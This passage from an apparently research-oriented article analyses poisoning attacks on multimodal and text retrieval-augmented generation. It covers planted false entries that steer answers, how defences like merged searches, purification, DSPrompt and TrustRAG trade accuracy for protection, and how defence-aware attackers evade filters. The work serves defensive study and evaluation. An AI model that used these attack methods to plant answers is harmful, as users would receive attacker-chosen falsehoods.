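Poisoned entries that dominate one branch would control that branch's answer, but it would count as only one vote in three. The risk is greater if the system tries to choose the more reliable branch. Dirty-label entries filled 93% of the places in the photograph search and would all name Norvane. The question search might return unpoisoned passages about three different aircraft, each with a different developer. A system that measures reliability by agreement within a branch would then choose the poisoned one.

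The two branches are also less independent than they look, because a false entry that ranks high in both searches would get two votes. Assigning each entry to only one branch would prevent this, but five separate poisoned entries could still fill most of both lists.

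## When the protection is worth the lost accuracy

All of these defences prevent some planted answers during an attack but lose some correct answers at other times. They become more worthwhile as users encounter poisoned entries more often. The published figures are enough to estimate how often that must happen for the protection to be worth the lost accuracy.

### The break-even share

Let q be the share of questions that an attacker has targeted, a the clean accuracy that a defence loses, and s the amount by which it lowers the attack success rate. Let h be the harm of a planted answer relative to an ordinary mistake, so h = 10 means a planted answer does as much damage as ten ordinary mistakes.

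On the untargeted questions, which make up 1 − q of the total, the defence adds a mistakes per question. On the targeted ones it prevents s planted answers per question, each worth h. The defence pays when the second amount is larger than the first:

q · h · s > (1 − q) · a

Collecting the terms in q gives the break-even share:

q > a / (a + h · s)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the same rule for medicine. A doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease exceeds L / (L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy person and P is the profit from treating a sick one. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) applies the rule to text filters, which should block a document when the probability that it is malicious reaches 1 / (1 + h), where h is the harm ratio. The paper's example ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20 give thresholds of 50%, 17%, 9% and 5%. Blocking removes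 a document whether or not it is malicious, which corresponds to a = s in the formula above.

Only the ratio of a to s matters, so the InfoSeek results can go in as counts out of 20 questions:

| Search | Poison | Correct answers lost | Planted answers prevented | Break-even, h = 1 | Break-even, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lists | Clean-label | 7 | 6 | 54% | 10% |
| Merged lists | Dirty-label | 7 | 3 | 70% | 19% |
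| Photograph only | Clean-label | 12 | 7 | 63% | 15% |
| Photograph only | Dirty-label | 12 | 3 | 80% | 29% |
| Question only | Clean-label | 16 | 4 | 80% | 29% |
| Question only | Dirty-label | 16 | 12 | 57% | 12% |

If a planted answer is no worse than any other mistake, none of these searches is worth its lost accuracy until attackers target more than half of all questions. The higher figure for each search is safer to plan with, since an attacker who knows the defence can choose the poison it handles worse. The percentages are also uncertain because they depend on small counts. Merging's break-even share would have been 78% if it had prevented 2 dirty-label answers instead of 3, and 64% if it had prevented 4.

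### When preventing an attack still leaves a wrong answer

The formula gives the defence full credit of h for every planted answer it prevents, which assumes that the user gets the correct answer instead. That favours the defence. If the user gets some other wrong answer, the saving is only h − 1, which is nothing at all when h = 1. With g for the rise in accuracy on targeted questions, the exact rule is:

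q > a / (a + (h − 1) · s + g)

The two versions agree when g = s. They differ for the question-only search, which got only 3 of 20 answers right with no attack. Poison is unlikely to have raised that number, so at most 3 of the 12 dirty-label answers that the search prevented can have become correct. Its break-even share at h = 1 is then at least 84%, rather than 57%. At h = 10 the correction only raises the share from 12% to 13%, because nearly all the benefit comes from avoiding the planted answer.

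The drop s is also a net figure. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison and with and without a defence. They found that text defences prevented some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer on questions where it had not appeared before. A drop of three planted answers could therefore mean that the defence prevented five and introduced two.

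The rule compares a defence only with doing nothing, but an operator who expects heavy poisoning could also stop searching, which would keep planted entries from reaching the model. If the model that Kim and colleagues trained, which scored 18.6% on InfoSeek without searching, replaced the joint search, a would be about 0.76, and against dirty-label poison s would be 1.00 and g about 0.19. The break-even share would then be 8% at h = 10, compared with 19% for merging, and 80% at h = 1. The estimate is rough because it mixes two experiments, but current models store more facts, which should make switching the search off look better still.

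### How large the two unknowns might be

Nobody seems to have measured q for image-and-text systems. The nearest evidence concerns web pages, where *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that 16.7% to 23.4% of the pages three research agents retrieved were user-generated. Outsiders could alter these pages, but the share they have actually altered must be far smaller.

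Google looked for planted instructions aimed at AI systems in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, though neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. We can't calculate q from this increase without a starting level, and planted instructions are a different attack from false image-text pairs.

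If attackers have targeted 1% of questions, merging is worth the lost accuracy only when a planted answer is much more harmful than an ordinary mistake. For clean-label poison, it would have to be at least about 116 times as harmful, and for dirty-label poison, about 231 times.

Some planted answers might be that harmful. An ordinary mistake is more or less random, whereas the attacker picks the answer and gives the same one to everybody who asks. If someone photographs a wild mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat, an attacker can make sure the mistake is the deadly one. For a question about who developed the Boeing 707, h is probably close to 1. *Poisoned-MRAG* gives examples ranging from an answer that promotes the attacker's brand of car to a false report that a patient is in critical condition and false signals to a self-driving vehicle.

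Even when the stakes are high, h may not be large, because ordinary mistakes do more harm too. In the attack that Yang and colleagues tested on chest X-rays, some planted reports described a milder grade of disease. A system that made the same error without an attack, because it lost the right reference case, would harm the patient just as much. In medicine, then, h may be fairly modest, and each point of lost accuracy may do serious harm. A defence that loses a lot of accuracy is easier to justify when ordinary mistakes do little harm and the attacker's preferred mistake does much more, as in a shopping assistant that mostly gets colours and sizes wrong but could send buyers to a fraudulent seller.

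### Defending only some questions

An operator does not have to defend every question. Suppose a check flags a share t of the targeted questions and a share f of the others, and the system uses the defence only on flagged questions. If those questions respond to the defence like the rest, the break-even share becomes:

q > f · a / (f · a + t · h · s)

With t = 0.90, f = 0.05 and h = 1, merging would be worth the lost accuracy once attackers targeted 6% of questions with clean-label poison or 11% with dirty-label poison. If the check flagged both groups equally often, these thresholds would return to the original 54% and 70%.

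Eletter and colleagues measured the effect of selective use. Compared with ordinary multimodal RAG, their Field-Selector scored 2.7 points lower with accurate text and 26.1 points higher with false text, so it breaks even when 9% of questions come with false text. TextTrust, the cheaper method, lost 7.2 points and gained 27.5, so it breaks even at 21%. Both break-even shares use scores measured with false text instead of the favourable assumption, but they depend on that text having been easy to spot.

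Eletter and colleagues rank the methods by a "balanced" score, the plain average of each method's scores with accurate text and with false text. That average suits a system where half of all questions come with false text. Most operators should give accurate text far more weight, which favours ordinary RAG most, then Field-Selector, then TextTrust.

A filter's detection rate can collapse without warning. Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter that caught every poisoned document in a medical collection. They then padded the poisoned documents with shuffled words to match the length of genuine ones. The filter still scored a random poisoned document above a random clean one about 95% of the time, so an operator who monitored only the ranking would have thought it was still working. But it missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents because their scores now fell below its fixed threshold. With the threshold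 reset to flag 5% of clean documents, it missed 32.1%.

An operator can use a question's subject to decide whether to apply the protection, which avoids the need for a detector. The operator may know that questions about medicines are riskier than questions about aircraft, or that outsiders can edit only some entries. The operator then applies the rule to each group separately, using that group's values of q, h, a and s. Searching by text alone might suit risky questions in which users nearly always type the product's full name, because it would lose little accuracy on them.

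### Rewording, removing duplicates and purifying images

Liu and colleagues also tested three defences in *Poisoned-MRAG* that keep the joint query. In the first, GPT-4 wrote five rewordings of each question, and the system searched with those and the original photograph. The idea is that the false text begins with the user's exact question and should match a reworded one less well. In the second, the system deleted entries whose image files were exact copies of one another. The results for both come from the 50 questions per dataset of the main experiment:

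| Dataset and defence | Clean-label attack success | Accuracy under clean-label attack | Dirty-label attack success | Accuracy under dirty-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek, none | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| InfoSeek, rewording | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| InfoSeek, no duplicates | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| OVEN, none | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| OVEN, rewording | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
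| OVEN, no duplicates | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Rewording helped only against clean-label poison on InfoSeek. A dirty-label entry still contains the user's photograph, which rewording doesn't change. Results were more discouraging in a larger test by Edemacu and Shokri, with 230 questions from one dataset and 2,511 from another. Across 16 combinations of dataset, retriever and answering model, rewording lowered the success rate of their false captions by an average of 2.5 points and never by more than 4.5. On the smaller dataset, accuracy under attack also fell in seven of the eight combinations. With CLIP and BLIP-2, for instance, attack success fell from 50.0% to 48.5% and accuracy from 31.3% to 27.4%. At h = 1, a defence that lowers accuracy even under attack isn't worth using at any value of q unless it also improves ordinary answers.

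Removing duplicates helped against dirty-label poison because the attacker had used the same photograph in all five entries, so only one survived. That entry still planted the attacker's answer on 27 of the 50 InfoSeek questions and 39 of the 50 OVEN questions. Removing duplicates did nothing against clean-label poison, whose altered images all differ. Because changing a single pixel makes a file different, the defence works only against attackers who don't vary their copies.

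Deleting duplicates could plausibly lower clean accuracy, which the test did not measure. If several passages of one encyclopedia article carry the same picture, most of the article could be deleted. On InfoSeek, the system correctly answered 21 of the 23 questions on which the planted answer did not appear, so the useful entry had probably survived in most of those cases. If the defence lowered clean accuracy by five points, its break-even share against dirty-label poison would be 10% at h = 1. That share would reach the 70% that merging needs only if the defence lost almost every correct answer.

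The third defence, purification, applies a transformation to remove fine alterations made by the attacker, then uses an image-generating model to restore the image's content. Liu and colleagues purified all 335,135 images in the OVEN collection, along with the poisoned ones. Clean-label attack success fell by 0.66, but dirty-label success fell by only 0.04, since dirty-label attacks use unaltered photographs, which contain no alterations to remove. Clean accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.70, perhaps because purification also blurs details that the retriever needs.

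At h = 1, the break-even shares are 15% for clean-label poison and 75% for dirty-label poison. Accuracy under clean-label attack stayed 0.20 below its original level. If that level was 0.82, accuracy under attack rose by 0.54 rather than the full 0.66, and the clean-label break-even share becomes 18%. Purifying the images took about 23 hours on four A100 processors, or roughly one second of processor time per image. A fixed collection needs purifying only once, but an operator would have to purify each new image as it arrived.

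### Adapting the encoder

*DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, August 2026) changes the encoder and leaves the query and the knowledge base alone. They reason that a genuine entry scores well because its content is relevant, while a poisoned entry with an altered image scores well because the encoder is too sensitive to tiny pixel changes. A less sensitive encoder would rank the poisoned entry lower without much effect on genuine ones.

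DSPrompt trains only soft prompts, which are short lists of numbers that the encoder processes alongside the image or text. Retraining the whole encoder would take a lot of compute and could damage what it has learned. Each layer gets its own soft prompts and discards them before the next layer. The bottom third of the layers get one each, the middle third get two and the top third get four, because the top layers do most of the matching between images and words. The prompts amount to less than 1% of the encoder's parameters.

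Training alternates between two steps on 5,000 questions. An attacking program makes poisoned entries that rank well under the current encoder. The soft prompts then change to push those entries below the honest ones, with a penalty for moving the embeddings of honest material:

drift penalty = squared distance between an item's new and original embeddings

In a test on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, training lowered the average similarity between queries and poisoned entries from 0.68 to 0.53, but only from 0.67 to 0.64 for unpoisoned entries.

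All values in the table are percentages. The agreement columns show how often the system's answer with poison present matched its original answer without poison. "Relevance kept" compares the relevance of the first three results with that of the original ones, as judged by the original encoder.

| Test | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Agreement, before | Agreement, after | Relevance kept |
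|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 81.2 | 6.7 | 17.7 | 93.2 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 4.4 | 39.8 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| WebQA | 87.0 | 0.6 | 14.7 | 80.2 | 69.5 |
| InfoSeek, clean-label | 60.0 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 92.9 |

DSPrompt had trained against the kind of attack used in the first two tests, but not the kinds used in the last two. On Places365, the attack success rate stayed at about 6.7% when the number of poisoned entries rose from one to ten. The loss of relevance on WebQA shows that legitimate results can change considerably.

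None of these columns is clean accuracy, so a is missing, but the InfoSeek figures allow an estimate. Poison reached the first three results on 9 of the 50 questions. The answers agreed with the original on 35 questions. Six answers were planted, presumably all among the 9, so at most 3 of the 9 can have agreed. The answer therefore changed on 6 to 9 of the 41 questions with no poison in the first three results. If every changed answer had been correct before, the clean loss would be 15 to 22 points and the break-even share at h = 1 would be 23% to 31%. The true figures are probably lower, because some of the original answers would have been wrong and some new ones equally good.

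DSPrompt increased the time per question on Places365 from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds. RoCLIP, an earlier defence that matches retrieved images with new texts, took 11.1 seconds and reduced attack success on InfoSeek only from 60% to 58%. An operator who adopts DSPrompt must also re-embed the whole knowledge base once.

The protection has two gaps. Liu, Lai and colleagues did not test dirty-label poison, and DSPrompt would probably do little against it, because two copies of the same photograph match perfectly under any encoder. The test attacks also seem to have targeted the original encoder, and an attacker who had the adapted encoder could target that instead.

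### Which comparisons are fair

The three changes to the search can be compared directly because Liu and colleagues tested them on the same 20 questions. Rewording and removing duplicates were both tested on another set of 50. The undefended InfoSeek results were almost the same on both sets, so comparing across them is reasonable when the differences are large. The gap in dirty-label attack success between removing duplicates (0.54) and merging (0.85) is probably real, but the smaller gap in clean-label success between rewording (0.74) and merging (0.65) may not be.

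Purification results are available only for OVEN, where the system started from a lower accuracy. The fairest comparison is with question-only search on the same collection, which left almost no correct answers. If that search started from the same accuracy as the main experiment, its break-even share at h = 1 would be a little over 50%. This is far above purification's 15% for clean-label poison but below its 75% for dirty-label poison.

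DSPrompt's results are the hardest to compare with the others. Its test, like that of *Poisoned-MRAG*, took questions from InfoSeek and used the clean-label attack, but the retriever was different, the attacker altered the images half as strongly, and a much weaker model, LLaVA with 7 billion parameters, wrote the answers. That model also received only the texts of the retrieved entries, so it could not reject a false entry because its picture looked wrong. Attack success before the defense was applied was 60%, compared with 94% in *Poisoned-MRAG*. Because a 48-point fall from 60% is not equivalent to one from 94%, DSPrompt is better compared with RoCLIP in the same test.

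*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, notes that studies seldom report the size of the trade-off between protection and usefulness on a shared scale. The break-even share is one such scale, but calculating it requires a defence's clean accuracy. Of the four defences that keep the joint query, only purification has a published figure for clean accuracy.

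## How the trade-off should be measured

Liu and colleagues measured clean accuracy for the three changes to the search, but on only 20 questions per dataset. A different set of 20 questions would have given somewhat different figures. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well.

### What 20 questions can settle

The textbook interval takes the observed rate p from n questions and goes 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 0.85 to 1.05, which is impossible, and for 20 out of 20 it has no width at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both faults on a real benchmark of 20 questions. In their simulations, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson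 interval, among others, for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Applied to clean accuracy on InfoSeek, it gives:

| Search | Correct out of 20 | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and question | 19 | 0.95 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| Merged lists | 12 | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Photograph only | 7 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.57 |
| Question only | 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.36 |

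The slight overlap between the intervals for the joint search and merging is not a reason to doubt the difference between them. Both searches were tested on the same 20 questions, so hard questions were hard for both. McNemar's test therefore uses only the questions that one search got right and the other got wrong. If the two searches were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the test computes how surprising the actual split would be. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the mid-p version of the test for small samples.

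The published totals don't give the split, but they limit it. The joint search missed one question, so merging can have beaten it on one question at most. The seven-question gap must then be a split of 7 to 0 or 8 to 1. The same reasoning gives a range of p-values for other comparisons, where a low value means that chance is an unlikely explanation:

| Comparison on InfoSeek | Counts out of 20 | Possible mid-p values |
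|---|---|---|
| Correct, no attack: joint and merged | 19 and 12 | 0.008 to 0.02 |
| Correct, no attack: merged and photograph only | 12 and 7 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| Correct, no attack: merged and question only | 12 and 3 | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| Correct, no attack: photograph only and question only | 7 and 3 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| Planted, clean-label: joint and merged | 19 and 13 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Planted, clean-label: joint and question only | 19 and 15 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
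| Planted, dirty-label: joint and merged | 20 and 17 | 0.13 |
| Planted, dirty-label: merged and question only | 17 and 8 | 0.002 to 0.02 |

The loss of accuracy is well supported for all three defences, since the two single searches lost even more than merging did. The advantage of the question-only search against dirty-label poison is also well supported. The results do not reliably rank merging above the photograph-only search or rank the two single searches against each other, and it is unclear whether merging has any effect against dirty-label poison. With eight comparisons, a p-value as high as 0.04 is also weak evidence.

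A file with one row per question would narrow each range to a single value. If merging correctly answered every question that the photograph-only search did, the value for that pair would be 0.03, and merging would probably be the better of the two. If the two searches succeeded on largely different questions, the value could be 0.26, and an operator might ask which kinds of question suit each search.

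### Four answers to every question

Paired results are also the basis of the protocol that Dahal and Xiong propose. For each question they save four answers, keeping the question, the attacker's chosen answer and the model the same. Here r stands for the share of questions on which the attacker's answer appears:

| Retrieval | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | r(c0) | r(c1) |
| Poisoned | r(p0) | r(p1) |

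A defence has prevented a target answer if, with poison present, the attacker's answer appears without the defence and disappears with it. It has introduced one if the reverse happens. Two summary figures follow:

net reduction = prevented − introduced = r(p0) − r(p1)

clean-target change = r(c1) − r(c0)

The net reduction is the term s in the break-even rule. The clean-target change measures how much more often the system gives the attacker's answer when nobody has attacked. It can't be used in place of the loss of clean accuracy, because a system that replied "I don't know" to every question would score well on it.

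Adding the two figures can mislead, as Dahal and Xiong show with TrustRAG, a text-only defence. TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by similarity, discards suspicious ones and has the model weigh the rest against its own knowledge. On one set of 100 questions, its net reduction was 0 and its clean-target change was +12. The attacker's answers appeared more often in clean conditions, on 29 questions instead of 17, and that increase accounts for the entire sum of 12, which could be mistaken for protection.

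### Mentioning an answer or endorsing it

Those counts came from string matching, in which an answer counts for the attacker if it contains the attacker's words. Dahal and Xiong also had a second model, GPT-4o mini, judge whether each answer endorsed the planted claim. They used 100 questions each from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, and Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches. The answering model was Llama-3-8B, with five retrieved passages. Besides TrustRAG, they tested an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword method and a simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence. The table shows how many of 100 answers counted for the attacker:

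| Questions and poisoned passages for each | Scoring | No defence | Caution instruction | Adapted RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | String | 60 | 72 | 60 | 60 |
| HotpotQA, one | Judge | 35 | 61 | 34 | 11 |
| HotpotQA, five | String | 96 | 94 | 91 | 32 |
| HotpotQA, five | Judge | 77 | 76 | 58 | 9 |
| Natural Questions, one | String | 64 | 70 | 42 | 46 |
| Natural Questions, one | Judge | 42 | 55 | 20 | 7 |
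| Natural Questions, five | String | 92 | 92 | 82 | 14 |
| Natural Questions, five | Judge | 59 | 65 | 47 | 2 |

On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20 under string matching, so it appeared to have no net effect. Under the judge, endorsements fell from 35 to 11. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, the adapted RobustRAG scored slightly better than TrustRAG under string matching but much worse under the judge.

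The ranking changes because TrustRAG writes long answers, with a median of about 170 words on unpoisoned questions, and often names the planted claim to reject it. For example, "One source credits Norvane, but Boeing developed the 707" is correct but contains the attacker's answer. A defence that makes the model explain its answer therefore looks worse under string matching than one that returns only a name. A software error in an early version of the test had a similar effect. It saved only the first line of the adapted RobustRAG's answers, which gave counts of 23 and 26 on HotpotQA instead of 60 and 91.

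Dahal and Xiong read all 40 HotpotQA cases in which TrustRAG changed the string-matching result. String matching had counted 20 planted answers as prevented and 20 as introduced. Of these, 16 of the preventions were genuine, but only 6 of the introductions were. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the planted claim while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore prevented 10 more planted answers than it introduced. The judge's larger net gain of 24 presumably includes questions on which the planted words appeared both with and without TrustRAG, but the model endorsed them only without it.

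The judge could also reply "uncertain", and did so for 10 of TrustRAG's answers in this test. Even if all 10 were endorsements, the total would be 21, well below 35. In a blinded check of 100 answers, the judge agreed with people on 64 of the 69 cases where both gave a definite verdict on endorsement. It agreed with them on only 50 of 68 cases about whether the answer was correct, and clean accuracy depends on that verdict.

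TrustRAG's effect on answer quality is unknown in this experiment. On 200 unpoisoned HotpotQA questions, the judge marked 29 of its answers correct and was uncertain about 147, so the true number of correct answers could be anywhere from 29 to 176. Without a defence, the range was 87 to 167. TrustRAG could therefore have greatly reduced the number of correct answers, left it unchanged or increased it.

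The uncertainty in the security results may also be larger than stated. The questions shared poisoned passages in groups of ten, so the 100 questions form only ten independent groups. Dahal and Xiong allowed for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. But Arawjo found that ordinary bootstrap intervals for paired yes-or-no results were too narrow even with 100 separate items. The gap between TrustRAG and no defence is large enough to remain clear with a wider interval, but the gap between TrustRAG and the adapted RobustRAG on Natural Questions, with a published interval of 3.9 to 24.3 points, is less certain.

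Other papers use different rules. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the response contains the target answer. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) uses a model to judge endorsement, but it defines usefulness when there is no attack as the share of questions the system answers, so a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. The choice of rule doesn't always change which defence comes out ahead. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), the same defence led under both string matching and a judge, usually by more under the judge.

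In *Poisoned-MRAG*, GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the attacker's answer and could reply only yes or no. Correctness can be just as hard to score as attack success. In the paper's example of the system working normally, the question asks who developed the aircraft and the answer is "Boeing 707". Judges might disagree about whether that is correct.

Arawjo's advice is never to run statistics on a judge's raw scores. For yes-or-no scores, closer agreement with people made false findings rarer but did not eliminate them. The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the answers and correct for the judge's average error. In its simplest form:

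corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge marks 70% of 300 answers correct. On 60 of those answers that people also label, the judge marks 68% correct and people mark 62% correct. Subtracting this six-point difference from 70% gives a corrected accuracy of 64%. The 60 answers must be chosen at random, so the 100-answer check by Dahal and Xiong cannot be used this way because they deliberately included extra difficult cases.

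### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

A defence can also look good because of the attack chosen to test it. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested seven text defences against 13 attacks, with 100 questions for each type of attack. Seven of the attacks plant a false answer, and six try to make the system refuse to answer. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers.

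The table averages their results on Natural Questions. The last column covers an attack called Phantom. The undefended system retrieved none of Phantom's poisoned text, so that column roughly measures clean accuracy.

| Defence | Success of planted answers | Accuracy under those attacks | Success of forced refusals | Accuracy under Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
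| Rewording the question | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Filter for unnatural text | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Filter for unusually large embeddings | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| InstructRAG | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| AstuteRAG | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| RobustRAG | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| TrustRAG | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support its answer and use its own knowledge if they don't help. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and combine that with the passages.

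TrustRAG gave by far the best protection, and none of the 13 attacks had a success rate above 0.06 against it. One of the refusal attacks had a success rate of 0.53 against RobustRAG, which can't be seen from RobustRAG's averages.

TrustRAG also lost 17 points under Phantom. Zhang and colleagues found in its logs that the filter often discarded every retrieved passage, even when all of them were harmless. They report that TrustRAG's accuracy was usually more than 20 points below that of an undefended system with no attack, though that gap includes losses from both the defence and the attacks.

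If the Phantom column is taken as clean accuracy and a planted answer is counted as no worse than any other mistake, TrustRAG breaks even when attackers target 23% of questions, RobustRAG at 34%, AstuteRAG at 14% and InstructRAG at 3%. The defence that stops the most attacks is therefore a poor choice for a system that is seldom attacked. InstructRAG's figure is based on a loss of one question in 100, and with a loss of four it would be 11%. The figure also depends on the model and the wording. Dahal and Xiong tested a minimal version of the same idea, a caution instruction, and it raised endorsement of the planted answer from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA.

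Attack success depended heavily on how much correct material the knowledge base contained. When Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per question, the success of one typical attack on Natural Questions fell from 0.62 to 0.11, and with 30 it fell to 0.03. Ordinary duplicates would help less, because the added texts began with the exact question and so were unusually easy to retrieve. Even so, results from a collection with one useful passage per question may be a poor guide to results from a collection with ten.

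### An attacker who knows the defence

None of those attacks was designed to get past the defence it was tested against. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) restates the usual standard in security research, that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to defeat it, and that success against older attacks alone establishes nothing. In the paper's own test, one layer of the defence looked for documents containing the user's exact question, and the attacker, knowing this, evaded it by leaving the question out.

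In *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), attacks designed to beat a particular filter succeeded up to 35% of the time. They succeeded more often than existing attacks on the same filter, but less often than attacks on an undefended system. The attacker needed access to the model, the retriever and the knowledge base. The test used 20 questions per dataset, so the confidence interval around 35% runs from 18% to 57%.

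A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the attack may have been weak. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) took a useful precaution by testing three defence-aware attacks on the undefended system before trying them on the defended one. None did better than the ordinary attack on the undefended system. One failed to produce any poison for 40 of the 72 test items, which accounted for most of its apparent difference from the ordinary attack. All three then failed against the full defence, which removed every planted text before it reached the model. This is good evidence that the defence stops these three attacks, but a stronger one might still get through.

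The structural defences have not faced this kind of test, since Liu and colleagues aimed all their poison at the joint search.

### A test for the search structures

A better experiment would keep the question, the attacker's answer and the knowledge base fixed and vary only the search. Dahal and Xiong ran their main defences on the same saved passages, and Eletter and colleagues also fixed the evidence in advance. Fixing the passages works for defences that act after retrieval, but changing the search changes which passages it returns, so a test of the search has to fix the knowledge base instead.

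Unlike in the original experiment, the searches being compared should return the same number of entries, because the number affects attack success by itself, as Liang and colleagues found with pictures. The design could be:

| Part of the test | Settings |
|---|---|
| Searches | Joint with three entries; joint, photograph only, question only and merged with six each; no search |
| Questions | 300 that name their subject, 300 that say "this" and ask for a fact, 300 that ask what the picture shows |
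| Knowledge base | Clean, or with five poisoned entries per question |
| Target of the poison | The joint search, the photograph search, the question search, or some entries for each single search |
| Record for each answer | Correct or not, planted answer endorsed or only mentioned, refusal |

When both single searches find the same entry, the merged list should be filled from further down the rankings until it has six different entries. The questions should be a random sample of each type, including those for which the joint search fails, because a deployed system will face those too. Clean accuracy should be reported separately for each type, because an average would hide large differences between them.

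Three hundred questions per type is enough for a useful answer. If a defence changes the outcome on a fifth of the questions and loses ten points overall, the 95% interval extends about five points either side of that loss. With 20 questions, it would extend 19 points either side.

The whole design needs 23,400 answers from each model. These would cost about $13 per model at the price Eletter and colleagues paid for GPT-4o mini to answer from text and one image. Six images per question and a stronger model would cost more, but cost doesn't explain why nobody has run such a test. Human labelling would take more work, with perhaps 100 randomly chosen answers labelled for each search and condition that matters most.

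The test should use several current models, because the choice of model can change how many attacks are left for a defence to stop. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted poisoned text markedly better than the other models they tried. Size alone may not help, since in Dahal and Xiong's experiments a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the planted answer 57 times and the 8-billion-parameter one gave it 60 times.

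Each attack should first run against the search it targets, with no poison aimed elsewhere, to confirm that it works. The security figure for a defence is its result against the most successful attacker, with prevented and introduced answers listed separately. Comparing the merged list with the joint list of six would show what splitting the query adds.
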